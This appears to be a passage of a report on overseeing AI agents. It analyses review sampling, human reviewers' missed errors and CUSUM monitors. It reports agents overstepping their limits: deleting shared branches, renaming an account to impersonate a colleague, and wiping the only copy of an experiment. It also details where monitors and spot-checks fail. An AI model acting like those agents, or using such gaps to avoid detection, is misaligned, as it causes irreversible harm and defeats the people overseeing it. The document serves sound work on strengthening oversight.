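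When overestimates and underestimates were treated as about equally bad, the staged method did best on two of the models and roughly tied on the third. When underestimates were treated as much worse, the recombination method did best because it tended to overestimate. Someone deciding whether to release a dangerous system might reasonably prefer it for that reason, though the overestimates might put off someone who must investigate every alarm.

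These results concern single tokens in tiny models, which is far from an agent's work over many days. Parulekar and Liu describe a closer match. This 2026 method, by Angell and colleagues, estimates how often a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed query. It pushes a copy of the model towards unsafe answers, collects them, and then corrects for the push. It needs far fewer samples than ordinary testing, so the measurements in a forecast like that of Jones and colleagues could take much less computation.

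## What periodic reviews and spot-checks miss

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, and every Monday a reviewer inspects 50 picked at random from the past week's 7,000. The reviewer will find some kinds of failure quickly and others hardly ever.

### How much agent work people review

The reviewer in the example reads 50 of 7,000 actions, or about 0.7%, which is a lot by current standards. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* infers from OpenAI's reporting that between 0.001% and 0.01% of the company's internal coding agents' runs reach a person for review. The reviewer's share is at least 70 times as large.

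*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) counted 33,596 pull requests (proposed code changes) that agents had submitted to popular open-source projects. About 61% had no recorded review, though some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment. About 16% had a recorded review involving a person. Projects seem to be getting stricter. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), 34% of projects with agents' pull requests accepted all of them without review in May 2025, but 13% did so in February 2026.

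Users let an agent do more without approval as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code work without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users still supervised the agent, and interrupted it in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, but they can only interrupt when they notice something wrong.

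### The chance that a sample contains an error

If each action is wrong with probability $p$, independently of the others, a sample of $n$ actions contains at least one error with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

To have a 95% chance of including an error, the reviewer needs $n = \ln 0.05 / \ln(1-p)$ inspections.

| Share of actions that are wrong | Wrong actions a week | Chance that 50 inspections include one | Inspections for a 95% chance |
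|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (isolated errors) | 7 | 5% | 2,995 |
| 0.8% (a partial fault) | 56 | 33% | 373 |
| 10% (a common error) | 700 | 99.5% | 29 |

The middle row uses the share of requests that Anthropic's routing error initially affected. A persistent fault of that size has a 30% chance of going unnoticed through three weekly reviews. Isolated errors are much harder to find. The reviewer will wait about 20 weeks on average to see the first one, and by then the agent will have made about 140.

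Auditors call this method *discovery sampling*. GAO's *Statistical Sampling*, a handbook from the audit office of the US Congress, gives the example of 500 records of which 1% are wrong. A sample of 225 has a 95% chance of including an error, whereas the formula above gives a sample size of 299. GAO's number is lower because exactly five of the 500 records are wrong, so each correct record the auditor sets aside makes the next one more likely to be an error. If the agent made exactly seven errors in the week, about 2,440 inspections would give the same 95% chance, still 49 times what the reviewer does.

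A sample of 50 correct actions is still consistent with an error rate of up to 6% by the rule of three, or 420 wrong actions a week. The usual formula for a margin of error doesn't show this uncertainty. According to a book from the National Academies Press, the estimated standard deviation of the total error is zero when a sample contains no errors, so the result looks perfectly precise.

### A fault that starts between reviews

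Suppose a fault makes every action bad once it begins. The Monday sample will almost certainly include a bad action, but nobody will see it until Monday. If the fault is equally likely to begin at any time in the week, it goes undetected for 3.5 days on average, or 3,500 bad actions, and for about a week at most. A bigger sample does not shorten the delay, because even a reviewer who reads all 7,000 actions does so on Monday.

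The sample can also miss a fault that began just before the review. If it began an hour earlier, only about 42 of the week's 7,000 actions are bad, and the 50 inspected ones probably include none of them. Averaged over all starting times, the sample misses the fault in one case in 51, and the fault then continues for another week. The reviewer can prevent this by always including the newest action.

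Damage can continue after a failure is discovered. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* describes an OpenAI incident in which an automatic monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. The agent in the example would take about 100 more actions in that time. At Anthropic, people almost always review a transcript within a week of its creation, but a sudden failure could produce far more flags than usual. At 50 transcripts a week, 5,000 flags would take almost two years to read, although the company would presumably work faster in an emergency.

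### Acts that nobody can undo

Discovering a failure late is still useful if the owner can repair the damage, but much less useful if the act was irreversible, even if the reviewer is certain to find it. Anthropic gives an example adapted from its incident log, in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A later review could establish what the agent had done but could not prevent it.

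Restoring an agent to an earlier state does not undo what it did to other systems. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent its last 81 turns waiting for an answer. Restoring the agent would not have corrected the account name. Wang and colleagues also cite cases in which restored agents repeated payments they had already made.

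In some settings, irreversible actions are rare enough for a person to check all of them. In Anthropic's study of almost a million tool calls by its customers' agents, 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, the agent in the example takes eight irreversible actions a day, or 56 a week, which is about as many actions as the reviewer already inspects. But a random sample of 50 has only a one-in-three chance of including any of them, and the reviewer would see it after it had happened. Claude classified each call on its own, so the true share may differ, and it surely varies between jobs.

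### When the reviewer does not recognise the error

So far the reviewer has recognised every error in the sample. People miss many errors in practice, so let $d$ be the share they recognise. The chance of discovering an error then becomes

$$1-(1-dp)^n.$$

If $d$ is 40%, isolated errors that occur once in 1,000 actions are as hard to find as errors that occur once in 2,500 would be for a perfect reviewer. The chance that a weekly review finds one falls from 5% to 2%. Finding one with 95% probability takes about 7,500 inspections instead of 2,995, but the agent takes only 7,000 actions a week. Someone who read all of them would recognise about three of the seven errors on average.

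Missed errors matter less when a fault spoils every action, because the reviewer gets many chances to recognise it. If the reviewer recognises 40% of errors, such a fault gets past the first Monday about 5% of the time instead of 2%. This assumes that each bad action gives the reviewer an independent chance to notice the fault. But if every report lacks the same database rows, a reviewer who accepts the first will probably accept the rest. Adding a second reviewer who also recognises 40% of errors would raise the share caught to 64% if the two reviewers' misses were independent, but Wang and colleagues expect checks that use the same information to miss many of the same errors.

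Single actions can also be misleading out of context. In the run with the renamed account, the agent reported in 81 of its 98 actions that it was still waiting for a reply. A reviewer who picked one action at random would probably get one of these and find it reasonable. Wang and colleagues had Claude trace 88 failed runs back to the first fault. Typically, the fault entered 18% of the way through the run and the visible symptom appeared after another two thirds of the run. Reading whole runs gives the reviewer a better chance of connecting the two, but takes much longer.

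A small drop in reviewers' accuracy can greatly increase their workload. *READY or Not* (2026) calculated how many cases an organisation must send to people to reach a chosen level of reliability. When the assumed success rate of human review fell from 90% to 80%, the average share of cases that people had to review rose by 23 percentage points to 76%. For 311 of the 496 policies tested, people had to review every case.

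An owner can measure $d$ by planting known errors among the agent's actions and counting how many the reviewer reports. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* recommends such tests but found no published ones for reviewers of AI agents' work at these companies. Reviewers who suspect a test may be more careful than usual, so the measured rate is likely too high.

### What review costs

Fifty inspections could take an hour or several months, depending on the work. In *FinancialAuditBench*, agents took a median of 8 to 12 minutes to complete an auditing document that would take a person an estimated 3 to 10 hours without AI. If the only reliable check were to redo the work, checking 50 documents would take a person 150 to 500 hours. Review is usually quicker than that, but it seems to take somewhat longer when the work is AI's. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 conversations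 about code, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for code written by people.

Owners can give some of this work to AI reviewers. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a reviewer of short financial briefs in which another model had drafted the figures. The instructions stated the error rate and the cost of checking. In almost every review, Sonnet 5.5 checked either everything or nothing, and it switched between the two near the point where checking stopped being worth its stated cost. That may be sensible if the error rate is constant. But a reviewer who stops checking because errors have been rare will not notice when a persistent failure begins and errors become common.

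Using a stronger model may be cheaper than adding a reviewer. In the same study, a small model with a reviewer cost 2.2 times as much as a stronger model working alone and took 3.2 times as long. No errors got through in either case, though the comparison covered only 20 sets of documents.

### Better uses of the same effort

The reviewer could spend about 50 inspections a week in other ways. The figures below assume that the reviewer recognises every error.

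| Change to the Monday routine | Effect |
|---|---|
| Inspect one action every 3.4 hours | Average delay for a fault that spoils everything falls from 3.5 days to 1.7 hours |
| Review on a random day each week | The same delay rises to 4.1 days, but nobody can predict the review |
| Inspect only the riskiest tenth of actions | Chance of seeing an isolated error in a week rises from 5% to 30%, if that tenth contains five of the seven errors |
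| Approve every irreversible act in advance | All 56 get a check before they happen, and the other 6,944 actions get none |
| Inspect a different user's work each time | A fault that affects one user in 125 comes to light within three weeks, instead of having a 30% chance of remaining hidden |

**Shorter intervals** are the best remedy for a fault that spoils everything. For partial faults, the number of inspections matters more than their timing. Suppose the reviewer inspects one action in every $g$, and a fault spoils a share $s$ of all actions. The first inspection comes on average $g/2$ actions after the onset. The reviewer needs $1/(ds)$ inspections on average to recognise a bad action, and each one after the first adds $g$ actions, so the average delay is

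$$g\left(\frac{1}{ds}-\frac{1}{2}\right).$$

With 50 inspections a week, $g$ is 140.

| Share of actions the fault spoils | Average delay if the reviewer recognises every error | Average delay if the reviewer recognises 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.7 hours | 6.7 hours |
| 10% | 1.3 days | 3.4 days |
| 0.8% | 17 days | 44 days |

The formula leaves out the work that frequent inspections require. Somebody has to be available at night and has to relearn the agent's current work each time. Doing seven inspections together once a day would be more practical, and would detect a total failure after 12 hours on average if one of the seven always covers the newest action.

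Reviewing at random times increases the average delay in detecting a fault because it makes the gaps between reviews uneven, and a fault is more likely to begin in a long gap than a short one. Two reviews can be almost two weeks apart. Unpredictable dates still help if the agent, or the people responsible for it, might behave differently just before a review. Otherwise they add little, because a random sample of the whole week already covers nights and weekends.

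**Sampling by risk** works if the owner knows where errors are likely. The PCAOB standard calls one sample more efficient than another if it achieves the same objective with fewer items, and careful design can make a large difference. Software projects seem to sample by risk informally. Among projects that accept some code without review, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found that 69% of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. The weakness is that actions the owner considers safe are never inspected. If the reviewer in the example splits the 50 inspections equally between the riskiest tenth of actions and the rest, unexpected failures have some chance of discovery. The chance of seeing an isolated error is then 17%, still more than three times that of a fully random sample.

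Requiring approval for irreversible acts is the only change in the table that can prevent harm from the first bad action. For this to work, the harness must recognise these acts before they happen and make the agent wait, and the person must understand what they are approving. These approvals use up the whole budget, so a slow decline in ordinary work could go unnoticed.

**Separate samples for each user or server** help when a fault affects a few of them badly and the rest not at all, as can happen with sticky routing. If an agent does equal work for 125 users and one of them gets only bad results, 0.8% of all actions are bad. A reviewer who checks 50 new users each week has a 40% chance of reaching the affected user in the first week, 80% by the second and 100% by the third. Randomly sampling 50 actions a week gives 33%, 55% and 70%, because it returns to some users before it has reached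 others. Separate samples have no such advantage if the fault affects everyone equally.

### What spot-checks do well

Spot-checks are good at measuring common errors. If 10% of the agent's actions are wrong, the reviewer will almost certainly see an error in the first week. After four weeks and 200 inspections, the estimate of the error rate will usually be within about four percentage points of the truth. The FRC, which regulates British auditors, describes the same advantage in *Thematic Review Audit Sampling*. Sampling lets auditors judge whether a set of accounts is materially wrong as a whole without examining every item.

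A small sample can also support a decision about a large batch. In one of GAO's examples, an evaluator checks 180 of 2,500 typed records and accepts the batch if six or fewer are wrong. With this rule, the evaluator will usually accept a batch with 1.75% errors and reject one with 5.8%. The method assumes a steady stream of similar items, such as ball bearings. An agent's work fits that description until a persistent failure begins.

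A higher rate of random checks can reduce the total amount of human work. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) studied a system that may handle transactions automatically only when recent audits provide enough evidence that this is safe. On one dataset, people reviewed 23% of all transactions when the audit rate was 10%, and 27% when it was 5%. On two other datasets, low audit rates produced so little evidence that people had to review almost every transaction.

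Small samples are useful as a first check on a new system, but they can miss rare errors. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which describes a system of agents that reads and summarises research, reports a "sanity check" of 30 papers at each stage of the work. A separate auditing agent then checked the numbers taken from 30 papers and found no errors in the main ones. By the rule of three, up to 10% of papers could still contain such an error.

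Perhaps the greatest strength of a spot-check is that the reader does not have to decide in advance what to look for. Most of the silent failures in Wu's assistant came to light this way, which is a good reason to keep some of the 50 inspections random, even if most go to risky or irreversible actions.

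## Why human reviewers miss rare errors

Psychologists have found three separate reasons why a reviewer can miss an error that is on the screen. Attention fades during a long watch, people check a system less once they trust it, and people often miss rare things even while looking for them. The remedies also differ. A break may restore a reviewer's attention, for example, but errors will still be rare, so the reviewer may still miss them.

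### Attention that fades with time

During the Second World War, British radar operators on long watches sometimes missed the signals of enemy submarines. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem with a dial like a clock face. Its pointer moved one step every second and occasionally jumped two steps. Volunteers watched it for two hours and pressed a key whenever they saw a double step. They missed more double steps after the first half hour.

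Many later experiments have found the same *vigilance decline*. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reviews research in which people became worse at detecting infrequent, unpredictable signals the longer they watched. The decline may be smaller when the work matters to the person doing it. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) cites evidence that it may not occur when professionals read mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) in a clinic.

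Fading attention is probably a minor problem for a reviewer who reads 50 short actions every Monday. It is more serious for someone who watches an agent all day and approves its actions one by one.

### Trust in a reliable system

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simulated aircraft in 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. The system's reliability stayed the same for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose system had constant reliability noticed far fewer of its failures than those whose system's reliability changed.

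This is *automation complacency*, and tiredness alone cannot explain it. When participants only had to watch the automation, they detected its failures very efficiently, and changes in its reliability made no difference. People who monitored the engines by hand also did well, detecting more than 70% of the malfunctions, according to Gouraud and colleagues. Detection suffered when people had to watch a steady system while doing other work.

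People who use agents are often in this situation, because they hand over a task so they can do something else. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users. One scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked. Another checked a system's work at first but stopped after deciding it was doing a good job.

Silent failures can have severe consequences. Gouraud and colleagues describe the crash of an Eastern Airlines jet in clear weather. The crew were concentrating on a red light in the cockpit and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the plane was slowly descending.

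### Missing rare targets while looking for them

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed that people miss rare targets even when their only task is to look for them. Volunteers searching simulated X-ray images of luggage missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*, and experiments have also found it among trained radiologists and airport screeners.

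One explanation is that people demand more evidence before they report something rare. *Signal detection theory* separates this change from a loss of ability. Let $H$ be the share of targets that a person reports, and $F$ the share of clean images that the person wrongly reports as containing one. The function $z$ converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 93% becomes about 1.48. Sensitivity $d'$ and the decision threshold $c$ are then

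$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

Sensitivity measures how well the person can tell targets from clean images. A higher $c$ means the person needs more evidence to report a target.

Suppose a screener with a neutral threshold misses 7% of targets and raises a false alarm on 7% of clean bags. If the threshold becomes stricter, so that the screener misses 30% of targets, and sensitivity stays the same, false alarms fall to about 0.8% of clean bags. The next table applies both thresholds to 1,000 bags, ten of which contain a weapon.

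| Threshold | Weapons missed | False alarms | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral ($c = 0$) | 0.7 | 69 | 70 |
| Strict ($c = 0.95$) | 3 | 8 | 11 |

The strict threshold greatly reduces the total number of errors, so it would be sensible if all errors were equally serious. But a missed weapon is far worse than an unnecessary bag search.

The research supports this explanation well. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's thresholds were stricter by 1.8 standard deviations on average, a very large shift, while their sensitivity did not reliably change. Professionals and novices did not reliably differ. The true shift may be somewhat smaller, because effects tended to be larger in small studies, a common sign that weak results went unpublished. Few of the studies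 tested a prevalence below 1%, so they provide little evidence about reviewing an agent that makes one error in 1,000 actions.

The shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. Most of this feedback confirmed that there was nothing to find, which may have taught people to expect nothing. In some experiments on road hazards and cancer cells, rare targets made people more reluctant to report a target only when they received feedback. People who review agents seldom learn whether they were right to accept something, so they might be less affected, but other experiments have found the low-prevalence effect without any feedback.

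### Giving up early and mind wandering

People may also stop searching too soon. They usually declare an image clean faster when targets are rare, which is consistent with searching less of it. Wolfe's later model of the effect includes both a stricter threshold and an earlier stopping point.

Making people search longer has mostly failed to help, which suggests that stopping early is not the main cause. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several attempts. One team used an eye tracker to show people which parts of the image they had not yet looked at, and others imposed a delay before people could answer. Neither method removed the low-prevalence effect.

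People may also miss rare errors because they think about something else when there is rarely anything to find. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 60 people, who each searched 1,420 displays for a coloured T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, the program asked whether the person had just been thinking about the search or about something else. Nobody received feedback.

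People missed more targets when their minds had wandered. On displays that contained a target, the 10% group also reported more mind wandering. In most of the statistical comparisons, prevalence explained little beyond what mind wandering already explained. Dewis and colleagues concluded that mind wandering accounts for most of the low-prevalence effect, but probably not all.

That conclusion is tentative. The model that best predicted missed targets assumed that prevalence had no effect on mind wandering, and if so, mind wandering could not explain why the 10% group missed more. Response times also suggest a second cause. People took longer to declare a display clean when their minds had wandered, but rare targets made them quicker. The experiment varied prevalence but not mind wandering, so it cannot establish that one caused the other. It may also underestimate the role of mind wandering,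 because asking people about it may have brought their attention back to the task.

The three explanations are compatible, and their importance probably varies between tasks. But all of these experiments used targets that people could describe in advance, whereas a reviewer of an agent's work often has to find an error without knowing what it looks like.

### Programmers and an agent's hidden defects

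After their interviews, Dissanayake and colleagues ran an experiment closer to this kind of review. Thirty-six people who could program in Python each completed six short tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round the agent wrote one correct program, one with a silent defect and one with a visible failure. The program with the visible failure failed an automatic check, with a comment that described the problem. The program with the silent defect passed the check, although the instructions had warned that it covered only basic functionality.

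For example, one program had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not have revealed this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the balance should then have been zero.

The participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%, close to the 40% recognition rate assumed in the earlier sampling examples. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they still rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect.

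Most of the people who missed a defect had made some effort to check the program:

| What the participant did | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways, such as editing the code directly. The largest drop-off was between making any check and making a specific one. In 23 cases, participants only repeated the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work in general terms. In another five, they produced a result that exposed the defect but did not realise what it meant.

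Time spent on a task was a better sign of careful review than confidence was. People spent 10.8 minutes on average on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Heart rate and eye movements did not reliably distinguish these tasks. Python beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, while advanced Python programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference to the share fixed.

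The low-prevalence effect cannot explain most of these misses, because errors were common (the agent's first version was wrong in four of the six tasks). Reviewers of a more reliable agent would have less reason for suspicion and might miss even more. However, one participant admitted to checking less because the tasks seemed unimportant, and people may be more careful with their own projects. The results also depend heavily on the choice of defects, as participants fixed 75% of the silent defects in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest.

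### Does a visible failure make people more alert?

Several participants said that seeing the agent fail had made them more careful. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct program came in between. This suggests that a failure makes people alert and a single success can be enough to make them relax again.

The difference is large, but it comes from 12 people in one group and six in the other, and Dissanayake and colleagues call it suggestive. It remained after they adjusted for task difficulty. But people who had not yet seen a visible failure in that round fixed 39% of the silent defects. If alertness simply wore off, the rate should have returned to about 39%, not fallen to 9%, so chance probably accounts for part of the difference. The paper's figures are also slightly inconsistent. The overall success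 rate for silent defects that came after a visible failure is given as 40%, or 14 out of 35, but the successes in the two groups add up to 13. If the missing success belonged to the smaller group, its rate would be 18% instead of 9%.

Participants improved more clearly between the two rounds. After the first round, they saw how their programs had actually performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They did not check more often in the second round, but more of their checks exposed the defect, and they recognised it more often. Practice may explain some of this, since everyone had already completed three tasks, but reviewers who learn about an error they missed may also learn what to look for.

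### What experienced users do

The earlier figures from Anthropic on Claude Code can seem to contradict these experiments. Experienced users let the agent act without approval about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted it more often.

Anthropic interprets this mainly as a change in how users supervise. New users approved each action before it happened, so they rarely needed to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and stepped in when it needed correction. By this reading, experienced users supervise less often but choose better moments to do it. Skipping routine approvals may also add little risk, since most of the actions are harmless.

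Experienced users may instead have become complacent. Interruptions do not show how many errors these users missed. Only about a third of interruptions corrected the agent or gave it missing technical information. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which is easy to see. An experienced user could quickly stop an agent that is visibly stuck and still accept a program that ignores refunds. The comparison between new and experienced users is also flawed, because people who dislike an agent's work may stop using it before they become experienced.

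Newer evidence suggests that requiring a person to approve every action is a weak safeguard. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests and warned that manual review can become a habit. Most requests are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But the software vendor Hyrax describes a test in which people blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, a decline that resembles Mackworth's results.

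Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of its individual requests. People seem to read a plan carefully and then approve the steps almost automatically. Both readings may therefore be right, because experienced users may be good at steering an agent but bad at noticing a rare dangerous command. The usage data doesn't show that they are better than beginners at finding silent errors.

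### Planting errors for reviewers to find

If people miss errors because errors are rare, an organisation could make them less rare by planting some. Becker and colleagues tested this in four experiments with students. In the first, 102 people searched for a T among Ls. Each person searched 250 ordinary displays, a tenth of which contained a T, with and without extra displays. For one group, the extra displays were 50 that all contained a T, scattered among the ordinary ones. For another, they were a single block of 50, half of which contained a T. After each extra display, the program showed people whether they had been right.

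Both methods helped people find more of the ordinary targets. In a later experiment with scattered targets, the detection rate rose from 68% to 76%. False alarms stayed at around 2% or less, so people had not simply become more willing to report a target. Planting targets also worked without feedback, although feedback seemed to help with the kinds of target people saw less often.

However, the benefit was limited to the kind of target that was planted. In the second experiment, people looked for both a T and an O. If all the planted targets were Ts, they became better at finding Ts but no better at finding Os. Eye tracking showed that this happened because, after many planted targets of one kind, people looked first at shapes that resembled it.

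A company that plants wrong totals in an agent's reports may therefore train its reviewers to find wrong totals but not missing rows. It can only plant errors somebody has thought of, and most of the failures that got past the automatic checks in Wu's assistant were kinds nobody had anticipated.

### The cost in false alarms

Planted errors worked well in those experiments partly because a T is easy to recognise once a person looks straight at it. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) tested the idea on a harder task. In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and a third decides if they disagree. Chen and Howe compared this *double reading* with a system in which one person read each image and used the time saved to read images with planted targets. The planted targets raised the share of images with a target from 4% to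 44%.

The participants, mostly students, searched for blurred discs that resembled tumours. With planted targets they found more of the real ones, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%. In 1,000 images with 40 real targets, this would mean about 190 false alarms instead of roughly 70. The participants did not get better at telling targets from non-targets. Chen and Howe had hoped to run a clinical trial next, but decided they could not recommend one.

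Kunar and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they gave people false feedback about their performance. Sixty people without medical training searched 500 mammograms, 4% of which contained a cancer. The researchers told some of them, regardless of their results, that they were missing about 40% of cancers when most people missed 20%. These participants then missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms, again with no change in sensitivity. In another experiment, false feedback about both misses and false alarms increased false alarms without reducing misses. Explaining the medical importance of the task reduced misses without deception.

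When errors are rare, false alarms can easily outnumber real discoveries. The reviewer who inspects 50 actions every Monday sees an isolated error only about once every 20 weeks. In that time, a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about ten false alarms, and a rate of 20% would produce about 200, each of which somebody would have to investigate. Planted errors are therefore most useful when a reviewer can quickly confirm a suspicion, for instance by comparing a total with the original invoices.

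### Second readers and airport practice

It is also unclear how much double reading helps. Kunar and colleagues say it reduces the low-prevalence effect, but Becker and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive and say the method may be too expensive. Chen and Howe cite an experiment in which the second searcher usually missed the same targets as the first. A second reader of an agent's work would probably catch more errors by using different information from the first reader, such as the original data instead of the agent's summary.

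Another method is to ask people which item looks most like the target, instead of whether there is a target. When researchers did this, the low-prevalence effect disappeared. But this method produces a suspect in every image, including those without a target, and the effect returned when people then had to decide whether the suspect was a real target. A reviewer could similarly name the most suspicious action in every batch, but would still have to judge whether it was wrong.

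Airports have used planted targets for years. Many countries require *threat image projection*, which inserts a picture of a gun, explosive or other threat into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who reports it learns immediately that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take more training.

According to research cited by Becker and colleagues, detection rates rose at airports that adopted the system, and screeners found the work more engaging. The performance data are classified, so outside researchers cannot easily check how large the improvement is or which settings work best. The students' results suggest that the choice of pictures matters, because a screener who mostly sees planted guns may become no better at finding explosives.

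## Continuous monitoring and its limits

A program can check every action an agent takes, with no gaps between reviews, and it does not tire as people do. It still has to distinguish a sudden failure from errors that cluster by chance. An agent that gets one action in 1,000 wrong will occasionally make two errors within an hour, and if the monitor raised an alarm each time, its owner would soon ignore the alarms.

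### Page's cumulative sum

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published a rule for deciding when a few errors amount to a change. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, survey the theory that grew out of it. The rule, known as *CUSUM* (cumulative sum), uses two probabilities for each outcome $x$. One is the chance $p_0(x)$ of that outcome while the agent works normally, and the other is its chance $p_1(x)$ after a failure. The logarithm of their ratio is positive if the outcome points to a failure and negative if it is reassuring. The monitor adds up these values but never lets the total fall below zero:

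$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \ln\frac{p_1(x_t)}{p_0(x_t)}\right), \qquad S_0 = 0.$$

It raises an alarm when $S_t$ reaches a threshold $h$.

The reset at zero stops a good record from hiding a failure. Suppose an agent's normal error rate is 0.1% and a failure would raise it to 1%. Without the reset, 100,000 outcomes at the normal error rate would take the total to about −670. After a failure, the total would need another 48,000 outcomes to return to zero.

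A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. If $h = \ln \gamma$, false alarms are on average at least $\gamma$ outcomes apart. After a failure, the total grows on average by

$$D = \sum_x p_1(x) \ln\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)}$$

per outcome, so the expected delay is about $h/D$. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds 2.3 to the threshold, however rare they already are. As Xie and colleagues explain, no other rule can do much better when false alarms must be very rare, provided that outcomes are independent and both probabilities are known.

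### A rise from 0.1% to 1%

In the example, each error adds $\ln(0.01/0.001) = 2.303$ to the total and each correct outcome subtracts 0.00905. The information per outcome after the failure is

$$D = 0.01 \times 2.303 - 0.99 \times 0.00905 \approx 0.0141.$$

If the owner accepts one false alarm per 100,000 outcomes, then $h = \ln 100{,}000 \approx 11.5$, and the expected delay is $11.5 / 0.0141 \approx 820$ outcomes. An agent that takes 1,000 actions a day reaches this number in about 20 hours and makes about eight errors in that time. The reviewer who inspects 50 actions a week would need about two weeks to find one error.

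This threshold is stricter than the owner asked for. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) gives the time between false alarms as proportional to $e^h$, not equal to it, and the difference is large when errors are rare. A more exact calculation for this example gives about one false alarm in 30 million outcomes. A threshold of 5.8 would give about one in 100,000 and cut the delay to roughly 400 outcomes. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) describes how to set the threshold for yes-or-no outcomes by approximation or simulation.

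The owner also has to guess how bad the failure will be. In the next table, the threshold stays at 11.5 and the monitor stays tuned to 1%, but the actual error rate after the failure varies.

| Error rate after the failure | Average delay in outcomes | Errors before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 290,000 | 580 |
| 0.3% | 25,000 | 75 |
| 1% | 820 | 8 |
| 10% | 60 | 6 |
| 100% | 5 | 5 |

When the error rate is below about 0.4%, correct outcomes pull the total down faster than errors push it up, so the alarm goes off only if errors happen to cluster. A second sum tuned to 0.2% would detect a doubling of the error rate in about 30,000 outcomes, and an owner can run both.

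A failure can even make the total fall. If an agent starts sending reports with no figures in them, a monitor that counts wrong figures will find fewer errors than before. If an agent stops producing outcomes, as the digest agent did, the monitor has nothing to add unless it counts a missed deadline as an error. *Many Steps into One* (2026), a paper on agents' memory, notes that a badly tuned sum can take longer to detect a real change than to raise a false alarm.

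### One catastrophic act

An agent that deletes a database has made one error. In the example, that error adds 2.3 to a total that must reach 11.5 to raise an alarm, the same amount as a misspelled name, and the agent might not make any more errors.

A harmful action may not even be counted as an error. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* describes an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The agent finished the project, so the test recorded a success, and a monitor tracking outcomes would have been slightly further from raising an alarm.

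Xie and colleagues also describe an older rule, the *Shewhart chart*, which uses only the latest outcome and raises an alarm if it is extreme enough. This rule gives the best chance of detecting a change at the moment it occurs, but ignores the evidence in earlier outcomes. If the failure is a deletion, even an immediate alarm comes too late. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* therefore recommends layers of checks before an action, during it and across several steps. How strict the checks should be depends on the stakes, whether the action can be undone, and how much freedom the agent has.

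A check that runs before an action can prevent harm only if it recognises the danger. In the audit that found the cleared directory, a search for suspicious keywords missed 77% of the 65 unsafe actions, because the harm was visible only to someone who read the whole run. Three quarters of those actions were irreversible.

### Monitors that use indirect signals

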